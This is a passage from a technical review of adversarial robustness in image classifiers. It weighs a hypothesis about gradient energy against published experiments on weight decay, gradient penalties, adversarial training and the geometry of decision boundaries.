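Adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked images, did better against that attack, with an error rate of about 29%. But the adversarially trained model's accuracy fell to chance when Galloway and colleagues changed about 20 well-chosen pixels by large amounts. The model with weight decay was reasonably robust to both attacks, so lower energy seems to have given broader but weaker protection here.

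The gain on colour photographs was smaller. Galloway and colleagues trained a four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with and without weight decay (coefficient 0.001), and attacked it with 20 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD). For changes of less than 16/255 per pixel, weight decay usually raised accuracy by 3 to 6 percentage points, with a maximum of 6.8 at 5/255. For larger changes, the network without decay did better, but its accuracy had already fallen to around 15%. According to the paper, both networks also trained on attacked images after the first 50 epochs, so this comparison measures what weight decay adds to adversarial training rather than its effect alone.

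In a controlled experiment for *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020), Li, Fan and colleagues trained fully connected MNIST networks with several weight decay coefficients and attacked them with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Weight decay had no clear effect on accuracy under attack, but stronger decay clearly changed the networks' confidence in their answers. One would expect this if weight decay mainly rescaled these networks' output scores, since smaller scores lower confidence without moving the decision boundary.

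The four-layer network of Galloway and colleagues has no biases or normalisation layers, so halving all its weights divides every score by 16 and the energy by 256 without changing any robust radius. A fall in energy under weight decay therefore does not show greater robustness unless someone also compares the energy with the margin or attacks the network.

### Energy and robustness in the same networks

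Few of these weight decay experiments measured steepness as well as robustness. Abuduweili and Liu (2024) did both for fully connected networks on MNIST in *Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture Sensitivity*. They estimated each network's Lipschitz constant (its steepest slope) and its certified accuracy, the share of test images for which a calculation proves that no change of Euclidean length up to 1 can cause an error. They report the following results for a four-layer network with 128 units per layer.

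| Weight decay | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.5% | 58.3% | 102.6 |
| 0.0001 | 96.4% | 59.4% | 100.9 |
| 0.001 | 96.2% | 67.5% | 87.0 |
| 0.01 | 94.0% | 84.1% | 40.1 |

The third row is probably the most informative. Certified accuracy rose by 9 points while clean accuracy fell by only 0.3 points, so a loss of fit can hardly explain the gain. If the proposal were right, the less steep networks should have been easier to attack.

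A failed attack cannot inflate certified accuracy. But certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy, and weight decay can raise it by tightening the bound. Abuduweili and Liu used interval bound propagation, which calculates, layer by layer, the range of values each unit could take under any permitted change to the input. The method overestimates these ranges, and smaller weights reduce the overestimate. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the network being easier to verify rather than more robust.

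Abuduweili and Liu's other results suggest that steepness is only part of the explanation. A two-layer network with a Lipschitz constant of 76.0 had a certified accuracy of 86.4%. This was slightly higher than the certified accuracy of the four-layer network with the strongest decay, which was about half as steep and had almost the same clean accuracy. Shrinking the starting weights to 0.3 times their usual size raised certified accuracy from 58.3% to 72.0% but lowered the Lipschitz constant only from 102.5 to 99.7. Tripling the starting weights raised the constant to 819.6 and reduced certified accuracy to zero, even though clean accuracy was 97.4%. This agrees with the theory that steepness left over from initialisation makes networks fragile. The differences among the other networks could come from their margins, which Abuduweili and Liu acknowledge they did not include in the analysis.

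Steepness and robustness also moved in opposite directions later in training. In the same study, the Lipschitz constant rose throughout training, while certified accuracy rose at first and then fell. In *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, Patel and Montúfar (2024) trained a four-layer network with 200 units per layer on 1,000 MNIST images, from starting weights twice the standard size. Late in training, the average length of the input gradient dropped and robustness to attack increased. Unusually large starting weights make a network steeper at the start, which may be why its gradients eventually shrank while the Lipschitz constant of Abuduweili and Liu's networks kept rising.

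Patel and Montúfar also prove a link between average slope and robustness for networks with one input. Suppose the score at a point is above $\gamma$, and the data density within a distance $\epsilon$ of it is at least $c$. To reach zero within that distance, the score has to fall by more than $\gamma$, which adds more than $c\gamma$ to the data-weighted average slope. So if the average is at most $c\gamma$, the point has no adversarial examples within $\epsilon$. For example, if the density is at least 0.5 and the score is above 1, an average slope of 0.5 or less is enough. The argument relies on there being one dimension, where an attacker has to cross every point in between. In two or more dimensions, the score can fall along a narrow path that adds almost nothing to the average.

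### Learning rate, batch size and flat minima

Larger learning rates and smaller batches lower data-weighted energy, but Dherin and colleagues compared that energy with ordinary test accuracy, not with accuracy under attack. According to the first-order formula, networks with lower energy should resist small attacks better, provided that their margins do not shrink along with their gradients. This prediction is inferred from the energy measurements, so it is weaker evidence than attacking the same networks directly.

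Weight decay may also act partly through flatness. In *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?*, Saether, Kolic and colleagues (2026) found that weight decay slows the growth of the loss's largest curvature during training. In fully connected networks with strong decay, this curvature settled well below the usual stability limit. In convolutional networks, weight decay instead damped the oscillations that occur at the limit. If weight decay reduces the sum of the curvatures as well as the largest one, it lowers both factors in Ma and Ying's bound on data-weighted energy. But the study concerns training stability, and a tighter bound on energy can leave the actual energy and the robust radius unchanged.

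Galloway and colleagues mention that convolutional networks trained with SGD fitted the data less well than those trained with Adam, but lost accuracy more gradually as the PGD attack grew stronger. Khromov and Singh found that SGD also produces smaller input gradients than Adam at the same nominal learning rate. Together, these findings are consistent with smaller input gradients making networks more robust, but they come from different networks, and the poorer fit alone could explain the more gradual decline.

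### Penalising the input gradient

A direct penalty changes energy much more than weight decay or the learning rate does. The idea goes back to 1992, when Drucker and Le Cun added the squared gradient of the loss with respect to the input to the training objective. Their method computes derivatives twice, first with respect to the input to get that gradient, and then with respect to the weights to reduce it.

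Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, tested this penalty as a defence. They trained small convolutional networks on MNIST and on images of street house numbers (SVHN) and letters (notMNIST). They chose the penalty's strength by accuracy against FGSM attacks designed for other networks, and required at least 97% of the usual accuracy on clean images. For comparison, they trained other networks on FGSM examples with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel.

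The penalised networks strongly resisted attacks designed for other networks. Adversarial training was sometimes slightly better for changes of up to 0.3, while the penalty generally did better for larger ones. When the attacker had access to the network, combining the two defences worked best on SVHN, and the researchers say that networks with only the penalty seemed vulnerable. The study is therefore mainly evidence that the penalty protects against attackers who do not know the network. Examples that fooled the penalised networks also fooled all the others, and many looked like the digit the attacker was aiming for.

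Their penalty applies to the loss gradient, which shrinks when a network becomes more confident in correct answers. Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, instead penalise the squared norm of the logits' Jacobian, averaged over each batch. This is the data-weighted energy that Dherin and colleagues measure, so the Jacobian experiment is the most direct intervention on it.

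Computing the full Jacobian takes one backward pass for each class. Hoffman and colleagues avoid this cost by multiplying the Jacobian $J$ by a random unit vector $v$ with one entry per class. For $C$ classes,

$$\|J\|^2=C\;\mathbb E_v\|v^{\top}J\|^2 ,$$

so a single random vector gives a noisy estimate that is correct on average. Averaged over batches of 100 images, the estimate produced models almost identical to those from the exact calculation. Training took about 1.3 times as long as usual.

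They trained a version of LeNet on MNIST with several methods and measured the Jacobian on test images.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Jacobian norm |
|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 98.9% | 32.9 |
| Dropout (randomly switching units off) | 98.6% | 21.5 |
| Weight decay | 99.2% | 4.6 |
| Jacobian penalty | 99.0% | 1.1 |

Since energy is the square of the norm, weight decay reduced it by a factor of about 50 and the Jacobian penalty by a factor of about 900. Neither lowered clean accuracy. Hoffman and colleagues report that the Jacobian penalty also made networks significantly more robust to random noise and deliberate attacks. If low data-weighted energy caused fragility, a 900-fold reduction should have made the networks less robust.

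Pictures of the decision regions suggest why weight decay helps less than the Jacobian penalty. In a random two-dimensional slice through a test image, the boundaries were jagged without regularisation. Weight decay smoothed them but did not necessarily move them further from the image, whereas the Jacobian penalty did. Weight decay can therefore remove most of a network's energy without moving the boundaries much further away, probably because it also shrinks the scores. These slices are only illustrations, since the most damaging direction almost never lies in a random plane.

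Other penalties can also protect networks against attacks, sometimes better than plain gradient penalties do. *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density* (2024) compares several penalties on ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-100, using attacks that included 20-step PGD with Euclidean sizes from 0.1 to 0.5. Networks trained with a penalty that smooths the distribution of inputs implied by the classifier were more robust than those trained with a penalty on the input gradient.

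### Gradient penalties on ImageNet

Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) ran the most demanding test, in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*. They took an ordinary pre-trained Swin Transformer, a kind of Vision Transformer, and trained it for 100 epochs on natural images from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. During this training they penalized the $\ell_1$ norm of the loss gradient (the sum of the absolute values of its entries). They then ran AutoAttack with changes of up to 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255 per pixel, and compared the network with one trained on images attacked with three-step PGD.

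| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| Adversarial training | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

Penalising steepness at natural images, with no attacks during training, achieved 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training at 4/255. This seems to us the strongest experimental evidence against the proposal. The method also took about 63% as long per batch. A stronger penalty raised robust accuracy to 52.48% and lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 points. The best adversarially trained network in the 2024 comparison, a larger Swin Transformer, had robust accuracy of 59.56% and clean accuracy of 78.53%.

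The penalty lowered clean accuracy by 6.4 points compared with ordinary training. Some of this drop may come from blurring real differences between classes, as the smoothing version of the proposal describes. But robust accuracy already counts every clean mistake as an error, so the network gained far more from the penalty than it lost. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy slightly more, which suggests that the drop comes more from making a network robust than from this particular penalty.

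Robust networks are much less steep than ordinary ones. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured the average $\ell_1$ norm of the loss gradient on 10,000 validation images. The average was 3,892 for an ordinary Swin Transformer and 37 for an adversarially trained one of the same size, a ratio of about 100. For ResNet50, the figures were 3,013 and 57. Adversarial training does not explicitly penalize the gradient, so low steepness accompanies robustness even when researchers train only for robustness.

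If an ordinary training choice, such as the learning rate, cut relative energy to a quarter, the typical robust radius would double, according to the first-order formula. That would be a worthwhile improvement, but probably still far too small for an ordinary ImageNet network to withstand changes of 4/255.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found a similar contrast between images within the adversarially trained Swin Transformer, where the average gradient norm was 11 for images that survived a ten-step PGD attack and 76 for the rest. This comparison exaggerates the role of steepness. The second group contains about 41% of all images, including the 23% that the network misclassified before any attack. Misclassified images tend to have large loss gradients whether or not the network is steep there, because the loss has not flattened out.

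Earlier studies found gradient penalties much less effective on large datasets, and the activation function appears to be the main reason. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues took a pre-trained ResNet50, replaced its ReLUs with a smooth alternative, either GELU or SiLU, and trained each version for 50 epochs. The next table gives robust accuracy against AutoAttack at 4/255.

| Activation | Penalty: clean | Penalty: robust | Adversarial: clean | Adversarial: robust |
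|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| GELU | 60.34% | 30.00% | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% | 60.58% | 33.40% |

The penalty works nearly as well as adversarial training when the network uses smooth activations, but fails completely when it uses ReLUs. A ReLU network's input gradient is constant within each linear region and jumps between regions, so the derivative of the penalty with respect to the weights doesn't account for how changing the weights moves the jumps. Clean accuracy also collapsed, so the optimisation most likely failed. The ReLU result would support the proposal only if the network had fitted the data well, reached low energy and still been vulnerable to attack.

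Two further results show that a low average gradient does not fully explain robustness. First, the adversarially trained network had a slightly larger average gradient than the most robust penalised network, yet it withstood more attacks. Much of its steepness was at images it misclassified anyway. Second, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a network whose class gradients had to line up with the edges in each image but could have any length. It reached 35.02% robust accuracy and 76.80% clean accuracy. The alignment requirement may have shortened the gradients indirectly, but the result suggests that their direction matters too.

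### Hidden gradients and rescaled scores

Most attacks follow the input gradient, so they can fail when the gradient is uninformative, even if the network's decision boundary hasn't moved. This is a particular problem for research on energy, because the experiments deliberately make gradients small. Patel and Montúfar themselves note that small gradients make first-order attacks such as PGD less effective.

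Ross and Doshi-Velez found an extreme case in defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened predictions of a first. They divided the logits by a temperature of 50 only during training, which made the logits at test time so large that the loss gradient was too small for the computer to represent. FGSM therefore left the image unchanged. The network seemed robust to attacks designed for it, but attacks designed for other networks fooled it as easily as they fooled an undefended network.

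The same thing happens to a few images in ordinary networks. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that ten-step PGD failed on 0.25% of images for an ordinary ResNet50. The average gradient norm was 0.03 for those images and 3,021 for the others. AutoAttack, which uses several loss functions and includes attacks that need no gradient, succeeded on every image where PGD had failed.

Weak attacks can considerably overstate robustness, even after adversarial training. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that one CIFAR-10 network had 51.31% accuracy under 50-step PGD with changes of up to 8/255, but only 42.43% under AutoAttack. A network trained on FGSM examples of the same size had 84.89% accuracy on clean images but 0% under AutoAttack. Such overestimates make low gradients look more protective than they are. The FGSM results of Ross and Doshi-Velez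 are therefore weaker evidence than the AutoAttack results on ImageNet or the certified accuracies of Abuduweili and Liu, which do not depend on an attack.

Rescaling a network's logits can change the logit gradient and the loss gradient in opposite directions. Multiplying all logits by ten makes the logit gradient ten times as large. But for a correctly classified image with a two-class margin of 2 and a slope of 1, it reduces the loss gradient from $1/(1+e^2)=0.12$ to $10/(1+e^{20})$, or about 0.00000002. Training can therefore reduce a penalty on the logit gradient by shrinking the logits, and a penalty on the loss gradient by enlarging them, at least on images that the network classifies correctly. Neither change makes the network more robust, so a lower penalty doesn't show robustness unless the network is also tested with attacks.

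This may explain a result that seems to contradict the ImageNet measurements. *The Easy Path to Robustness* (2025) found that adversarial training increases both the average and the spread of the loss gradient's norm. The paper is about selecting training examples, which an ordinary network fits so confidently that the loss gradient nearly vanishes. An adversarially trained network is less confident, so it can have a larger loss gradient even if its logits are much less steep. The ImageNet measurements used validation images, on which an ordinary network still makes confident mistakes. In both cases, it would be fairer to compare gradients of the logit margin, divided by the margin.

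### What happens away from the data points

The penalties described so far apply only at the training images. A network could keep them small by being flat at each image and steep just beyond it, like the earlier example score, $1-100t^2$.

Some evidence suggests that the gradient at an image poorly predicts how the network behaves along the direction of an attack. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) counted the linear regions of a ReLU network along straight lines starting at an image. Lines in the FGSM direction crossed significantly more regions than lines in random directions. The number of regions does not measure how much the slope changes between them, so the network could still be roughly linear along the attack.

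On ImageNet, the gradient penalty protected images well beyond their immediate surroundings. It trailed adversarial training by 0.42 points at 1/255, 1.18 at 2/255 and 4.54 at 4/255. The gap stayed below 10 points under a 100-step PGD attack with changes of up to 32/255. The gap should widen if curvature matters more as the attacker moves further from the image. However, the adversarial training used changes of 4/255, and training with smaller changes might have increased its advantage at 1/255 and 2/255.

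Penalising energy over the whole input space does not solve the problem, because narrow spikes can fit the data with almost no energy. Karakasis and Sidiropoulos (2026), in *Penalizing Localized Dirichlet Energies in Low Rank Tensor Products*, studied this in models for which they can compute the volume-weighted energy exactly. Each model is a sum of terms, and each term is a product of one-dimensional functions, one for every input. For a single term $g(x)=\prod_n g_n(x_n)$ on the unit cube, their formula reduces to

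$$E(g)=\prod_n\|g_n\|^2\;\sum_n\frac{\|g_n'\|^2}{\|g_n\|^2},$$

where $\|g_n\|^2$ is the integral of $g_n^2$. The product can shrink exponentially as the number of inputs grows, while the sum grows only in proportion to it. For example, let every $g_n$ be a triangular bump of height 1 that falls to zero at a distance of 0.1 from a training point. Then $\|g_n\|^2$ is 0.067 and $\|g_n'\|^2$ is 20. With ten inputs, the product is about $1.7\times10^{-12}$ and the sum is 3,000, so the bump's energy is only about $5\times10^{-9}$.

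When Karakasis and Sidiropoulos penalised the total energy of such models, training tended to shrink the terms in this way and concentrate the energy around the training points. The spike version of the proposal requires this behaviour, which arose because the penalty was on volume-weighted energy. The gradient penalties that made image classifiers more robust all acted on data-weighted energy. Their success is therefore strong evidence against the idea that low data-weighted energy causes fragility, but much weaker evidence about how a network that minimised volume-weighted energy would behave.

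Karakasis and Sidiropoulos instead penalise the energy within small cubes around the training points,

$$\sum_i\int_{\|x-x_i\|_\infty\le\rho}\|\nabla g(x)\|^2\,dx ,$$

where $\rho$ is half the side of each cube. A very small $\rho$ gives essentially the usual penalty at the data points, and a large one approaches the total energy. With an intermediate value, a function has to stay nearly flat throughout each cube to avoid the penalty, so any spike around a training point has to be at least as wide as the cube. If the same penalty worked in an image classifier, an attacker would have to change at least one pixel by more than about $\rho$ to alter the label of a training image. Their experiments mainly concern regression with spline models, and extending the method to deep networks would be harder because the integrals no longer have an exact formula.

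## Do the boundaries of trained networks match the predictions?

The boundaries of trained networks do not match the prediction on the dataset where it is most precise, which consists of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions. A classifier that minimised volume-weighted energy would place its boundary at a radius of about 1.0014, almost touching the inner sphere. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, trained networks on these spheres and found that the boundary typically lay near a radius of 1.15, halfway between the spheres. The comparison is less direct for images, because nobody can calculate the lowest-energy boundary, but several studies have measured features that low energy should produce.

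### The concentric spheres

The main network had two hidden layers of 1,000 ReLU units with batch normalisation. Gilmer and colleagues trained it with Adam for a million steps on batches of 50 fresh examples, on average half from each sphere. They then tested it on 10 million new points from each sphere and found no errors.

The attack used to find errors returns to the sphere after every gradient step, so the correct label never changes. Starting from random points on the inner sphere, it found errors an average of 0.18 away. By comparison, the two closest of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

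In a two-dimensional slice through the input space along two random directions, the boundary closely followed the circle halfway between the classes. A typical inner example would therefore have to move about 0.15 straight outward to reach the boundary, roughly 100 times the distance that the low-energy calculation predicts. In slices along directions found by the attack, the boundary was badly warped. The network gave the inner label to the whole outer circle in one slice, and confidently gave it to some points of length greater than 2.

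The lowest-energy function makes no errors on either sphere, because it fits both perfectly. A small change to a point on the inner sphere can alter how the function classifies it only by moving the point off the sphere. Something other than a preference for low energy must therefore cause the network's errors on the spheres.

A simpler network makes the cause easier to see. It has one hidden layer of units that square their inputs, and its boundary is an ellipsoid,

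$$\sum_{i=1}^{500}\alpha_i z_i^2=1,$$

where $z$ is a rotated copy of the input. The network is perfect if every coefficient $\alpha_i$ lies between $1/1.3^2=0.592$ and 1. With unlimited data, training found such a solution. With a million training examples, at least 325 of the 500 coefficients fell outside the range, yet the estimated error rate was $10^{-11}$ or lower. A typical point has a small component along every direction, so coefficients that are too large and too small cancel out.

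The lowest-energy boundary would have every coefficient at about 0.997. The trained network's average coefficient cannot have been close to that. If its coefficients had varied around 0.997 with a standard deviation of 0.45, roughly the spread that 325 wrong coefficients suggest, the network would have misclassified about 46% of the inner sphere.

Gilmer and colleagues also started this network from a boundary with no errors. After 1,000 training steps, their attack could find errors again. Training had moved some coefficients out of range, which lowered the average loss but caused errors on a few extremely rare points.

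Part of the closeness is unavoidable for any classifier that makes errors. Gilmer and colleagues prove that if a model misclassifies a share $\mu$ of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt d},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations of the normal distribution. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% allows an average distance of at most 0.10. Doubling that distance requires an error rate of about 1.6 in a million. They trained 60 networks with three architectures and five training-set sizes, and whenever they could measure the error rate, the distance was close to this limit. Given their error rates, the networks were about as robust along the sphere as they could be, which leaves little for a low-energy bias to explain.

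As dimension increases, the average distance to an error shrinks by roughly the predicted factor, but the distances themselves are much larger than predicted. In fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack eventually stopped finding errors. The average distance settled at about 0.7 in 100 dimensions and 0.18 in 500, a fourfold drop. The low-energy calculation predicts a fivefold drop, from 0.0071 to 0.0014, for perturbations in a different direction.

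It is unclear whether the inner class is more fragile than the outer one. Gilmer and colleagues report distances only for the inner sphere. For one squaring network with 1,000 units in 2,000 dimensions, they estimate error rates of $10^{-21}$ on the inner sphere and $10^{-9}$ on the outer one. This is the opposite of what low energy would suggest, but the network could respond to at most half of the directions. Ignoring a direction causes errors only on the outer sphere, so the difference probably reflects the network's size. Their attack also stayed on the spheres, and an unrestricted attack might find shorter paths to the boundary from one sphere than from the other.

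### Slopes near the data

If training keeps data-weighted energy low, a network should be flattest near its training data and steepest in the sparse regions between classes. In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) examined a fully connected network that classified every MNIST training image correctly. They followed ellipses through the input space that passed through three training images of different digits, three of the same digit, or random locations far from any image. Along each ellipse, they measured the input gradient and counted how often hidden units switched from one linear piece to another. Both were lower near training images.

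The gradient result is weaker evidence than it seems, because Novak and colleagues measured the slope of the predicted probabilities, not the logits. With two classes, the slope of the probability $p$ is the slope of the logit margin multiplied by $p(1-p)$. This factor is 0.25 at the boundary and about 0.000045 at a confidently classified image with a margin of 10. So even if the logit margin had the same slope everywhere, the probability's slope would be about 5,500 times smaller at that image than at the boundary.

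Counting switches avoids this problem and suggests that the input gradient changes less often near the data. In the measurements described earlier, Khromov and Singh also found steeper slopes halfway between ImageNet images than at the images, but by less than a factor of two. The prediction seems right about the direction of the difference, though the difference in logit slope may well be modest.

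### The thickness of the transition

Yang, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models*, measured the width of the transition between classes. They drew a straight line from each training image to an adversarial example made from it, then measured the length of the part where the difference between the two classes' probabilities lay between two chosen values. The boundary thickness is the average of these lengths.

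In their experiments without adversarial training, the chosen values were 0 and 0.75. For a two-class linear classifier with weights $w$, the thickness is then

$$\frac{\ln 7}{\|w\|}\approx\frac{1.95}{\|w\|}.$$

The energy is $\|w\|^2$, so quadrupling the energy halves the thickness. Low energy should therefore mean a thick boundary, at least for linear classifiers.

Yang and colleagues trained several kinds of convolutional network on CIFAR-10. Networks trained without weight decay had the thinnest boundaries, and standard weight decay made them thicker. Mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels, made them thicker still. Boundaries became thinner each time the learning rate dropped tenfold. These results agree with the claim that weight decay and large learning rates reduce steepness.

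The networks with thicker boundaries were also more robust to 15 kinds of image corruption, including noise, blur and simulated weather. In separate experiments with adversarial training, Yang and colleagues varied the weight decay, the initial learning rate and three other settings. Networks with thicker boundaries tended to have a smaller gap between robust accuracy on training images and on test images.

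Doubling all the logits roughly halves thickness without moving the boundary, so thickness has the same weakness as raw energy. Mixup discourages confident predictions, so it would probably increase thickness even if the boundary stayed in place. But rescaling logits cannot change accuracy on corrupted images, so the networks that performed better on them must have differed in more than confidence.

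In high dimensions, a function can have a thin boundary and still have low volume-weighted energy. On the 500-dimensional spheres, the lowest-energy score rises from 0 to 0.75 within a distance of 0.003, while a score that climbs evenly between the spheres needs a distance of 0.11 to rise as much. The thin boundaries of ordinary networks therefore do not refute the proposal. The problem for the proposal is that training choices expected to lower energy produced thicker boundaries, and the networks with thicker boundaries were more robust.

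### Dimples in the boundary

The ridge-shaped function described earlier loses the correct label just off the surface where images lie. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) proposes a different shape that would be just as fragile. In this model, the decision boundary runs almost along the image surface, passing slightly below the images of one class and slightly above those of the other, with shallow bends, or dimples, in between. An attacker can therefore change an image's label by pushing it a tiny distance off the surface and across the boundary.

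In a later version of the paper, Shamir and colleagues divide training into two phases. The boundary first moves close to the image surface (clinging), then bends around the individual examples (dimpling). They show both phases in two-layer networks trained on points on a line in two dimensions and on a plane in three. For a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the boundary fell during the first few epochs and then fluctuated. They note that this distance was already small before training, so clinging can explain only part of why the boundary is close to the images.

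With a dimpled boundary, the network's score must change steeply perpendicular to the image surface. For example, if the boundary passes 0.1 below an image with a score of 1, the score's slope in that direction is about 10, which adds about 100 to the squared gradient. Shamir and colleagues argue that such slopes make training easier because the boundary can then separate neighbouring examples with gentler bends.

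A preference for low energy of either kind would discourage dimpled boundaries. Suppose the image surface is flat and runs through the middle of the input space. Averaging the score with its reflection in the surface doesn't change its values there, so the averaged function labels every image as before. But the averaging cancels the perpendicular slopes at the surface and lowers the energy. If real networks have dimpled boundaries, a preference for low energy doesn't explain them.

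To test whether attacks are perpendicular to the surface, Shamir and colleagues divided the length of each attack by the length of its component along the surface. A ratio of 1 means the attack stays within the surface. They first used synthetic data with 3,072 inputs and a 128-dimensional surface, where a random direction has a ratio of about $\sqrt{3072/128}=4.9$. On two kinds of curved surface, the attacks had ratios of 33 and 18, so they were much closer to perpendicular than a random direction would be. On a flat surface with a linear division between the classes, the ratio was 1.0001.

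The results on real images are much less striking. The last column gives the length of attacks restricted to the surface relative to unrestricted attacks.

| Dataset | Surface dimensions / inputs | Ratio for a random direction | Ratio for attacks | Relative length on the surface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 / 784 | 7.0 | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 / 3,072 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 6.2 |
| ImageNet | 3,584 / 150,528 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 5.7 |

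Attacks lie mostly off the surface, but mainly because most directions do. On MNIST and ImageNet, the attacks were less perpendicular to the surface than a random direction would be. The last column adds little further support, because the first-order formula predicts values close to those in the second-to-last column for any network whose attacks follow the gradient.

The location of the surface is also uncertain. Shamir and colleagues approximated it with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. The average distance between a CIFAR-10 image and its reconstruction was 7.9, while the average attack was only 0.30 long. For ImageNet, the figures were 39 and 0.15. This approximation is too coarse to show that the boundary follows the image surface at the scale of an attack.

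Even so, these measurements are evidence against a strong preference for low data-weighted energy. Such a preference would bring the ratios close to 1, as they are in the flat synthetic case.

### A boundary close by in many directions

If the boundary between two classes is nearly flat around an image, an attacker who moves perpendicular to the shortest route across it won't reach it. With ten classes, nearly flat boundaries would therefore allow at most nine mutually perpendicular attack directions, one for each other class. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, found many more. For each of 100 correctly classified CIFAR-10 test images, they searched for the shortest attack, then repeatedly for the shortest attack perpendicular to all the earlier ones. The search stopped after finding 50 directions for every image.

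Their accuracy figures for two ResNet-50 networks, one trained normally and one adversarially, imply the following shares of images that lie within a given Euclidean distance of a boundary.

| Distance | Ordinary, 1st direction | Ordinary, 10th direction | Adversarial, 1st direction | Adversarial, 10th direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46% | 12% | 5% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 89% | 12% | 0% |
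| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 28% | 4% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 60% | 19% |

Paiton and colleagues also sampled random combinations of the directions they had found. The distance to the boundary grew smoothly and slowly as they added directions, and it was usually not much larger between the directions than along them. They conclude that adversarial examples fill large, continuous regions, which contradicts both the isolated pockets that Szegedy and colleagues proposed and the idea that the boundary has sharp protrusions. However, they excluded combinations whose boundary lay outside the permitted range of pixel values. This removed up to 60% of the samples for the ordinary network and probably made the distances look shorter.

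The curvature measurements make narrow spikes unlikely. The boundary of a spike centred on an image would bend around that image in every direction. At every point measured, the boundary curved one way in some directions and the opposite way in others, like a saddle. Adversarial training made the boundaries near images flatter and moved them farther away, and the training method affected both curvature and distance more than the architecture did.

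Most directions in input space leave the image surface, so a random change points almost entirely off it. If the correct label held only within a narrow spike or ridge, random noise would therefore change the label about as easily as an attack of the same length. Ordinary networks withstand noise far better than that, so the boundary cannot be equally close in all off-data directions.

*Heating up decision boundaries* used random walks to study the shape of boundaries. A thin part of the boundary can lie very close to an image but have so little capacity that walks starting from the image rarely hit it, so comparing the hit rate with the distance to the boundary gives information about its shape. Defences against attacks made boundaries locally flatter by simpler measures, but the random-walk results suggested that irregular regions remained at a finer scale. Harmonic functions are smooth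 away from the labelled points, so low energy would not easily explain fine irregularities there.

### Image frequencies

A low-energy function changes slowly as its input changes, but it can still use fine detail in an image. A linear score whose weights form a pixel-sized checkerboard has the same energy as one whose weights vary gently across the image, provided the two sets of weights have the same norm. But natural images vary much less at high spatial frequencies, so separating classes by fine detail usually requires a steeper slope. If two classes differ by 10 units along a broad pattern and by 0.1 along a fine one, separating their scores by 2 requires a slope of 0.2 in the first case and 20 in the second. The energies are 0.04 and 400. A low-energy classifier should therefore rely mostly on broad patterns, and attacks on it should too.

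Attacks on convolutional networks often use high frequencies instead. In *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples*, Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues (2020) attribute this to the architecture, building on a theorem by Gunasekar and colleagues about linear networks. With fully connected layers, gradient descent favours classifiers with a small squared norm, which for a linear classifier is the energy. With convolutional layers whose filters are as wide as the image, it favours classifiers that use only a few frequencies. In a network with two such layers, it favours a small sum of the absolute values of the classifier's frequency components, so it can prefer a classifier with one large component to one with several small components and less total energy. Convolution therefore weakens the preference for low energy even in a linear model.

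The theorem does not determine whether the chosen frequencies are high or low. Ortega Caro and colleagues argue that small filters push networks toward high frequencies, because a filter confined to a few pixels cannot also be confined to a narrow band of frequencies. But a small filter that averages neighbouring pixels is still mostly low-frequency, so the argument depends on experiments.

Among linear and nonlinear networks of several types trained on CIFAR-10, attacks on those with small convolutional filters contained more high frequencies, especially when the networks were deeper. Networks with equally small filters but separate weights at each location showed much less of this effect, so small filters alone are not enough to explain it. The pattern also appeared on CIFAR-100 but not on MNIST, which has little useful high-frequency content.

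In a second experiment, Ortega Caro and colleagues directly tested which features the networks can learn by adding a faint signal to every training and test image. The signal was confined to one band of frequencies and revealed the image's class. With a high-frequency signal, a linear network with three hidden layers and small convolutional filters reached 98% accuracy, while its fully connected counterpart reached 41%, about the same as without the signal. Every network could use a low-frequency signal. This is good evidence that the architecture determines which frequencies a network learns to use.

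Attack success seems to depend little on the frequencies an attack uses. Vision Transformers with about 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 were vulnerable at lower frequencies than a ResNet-18 of similar accuracy, and removing the shared weights from their first layer lowered these frequencies further. The same attack still succeeded on at least 99.7% of images for each of these transformers.

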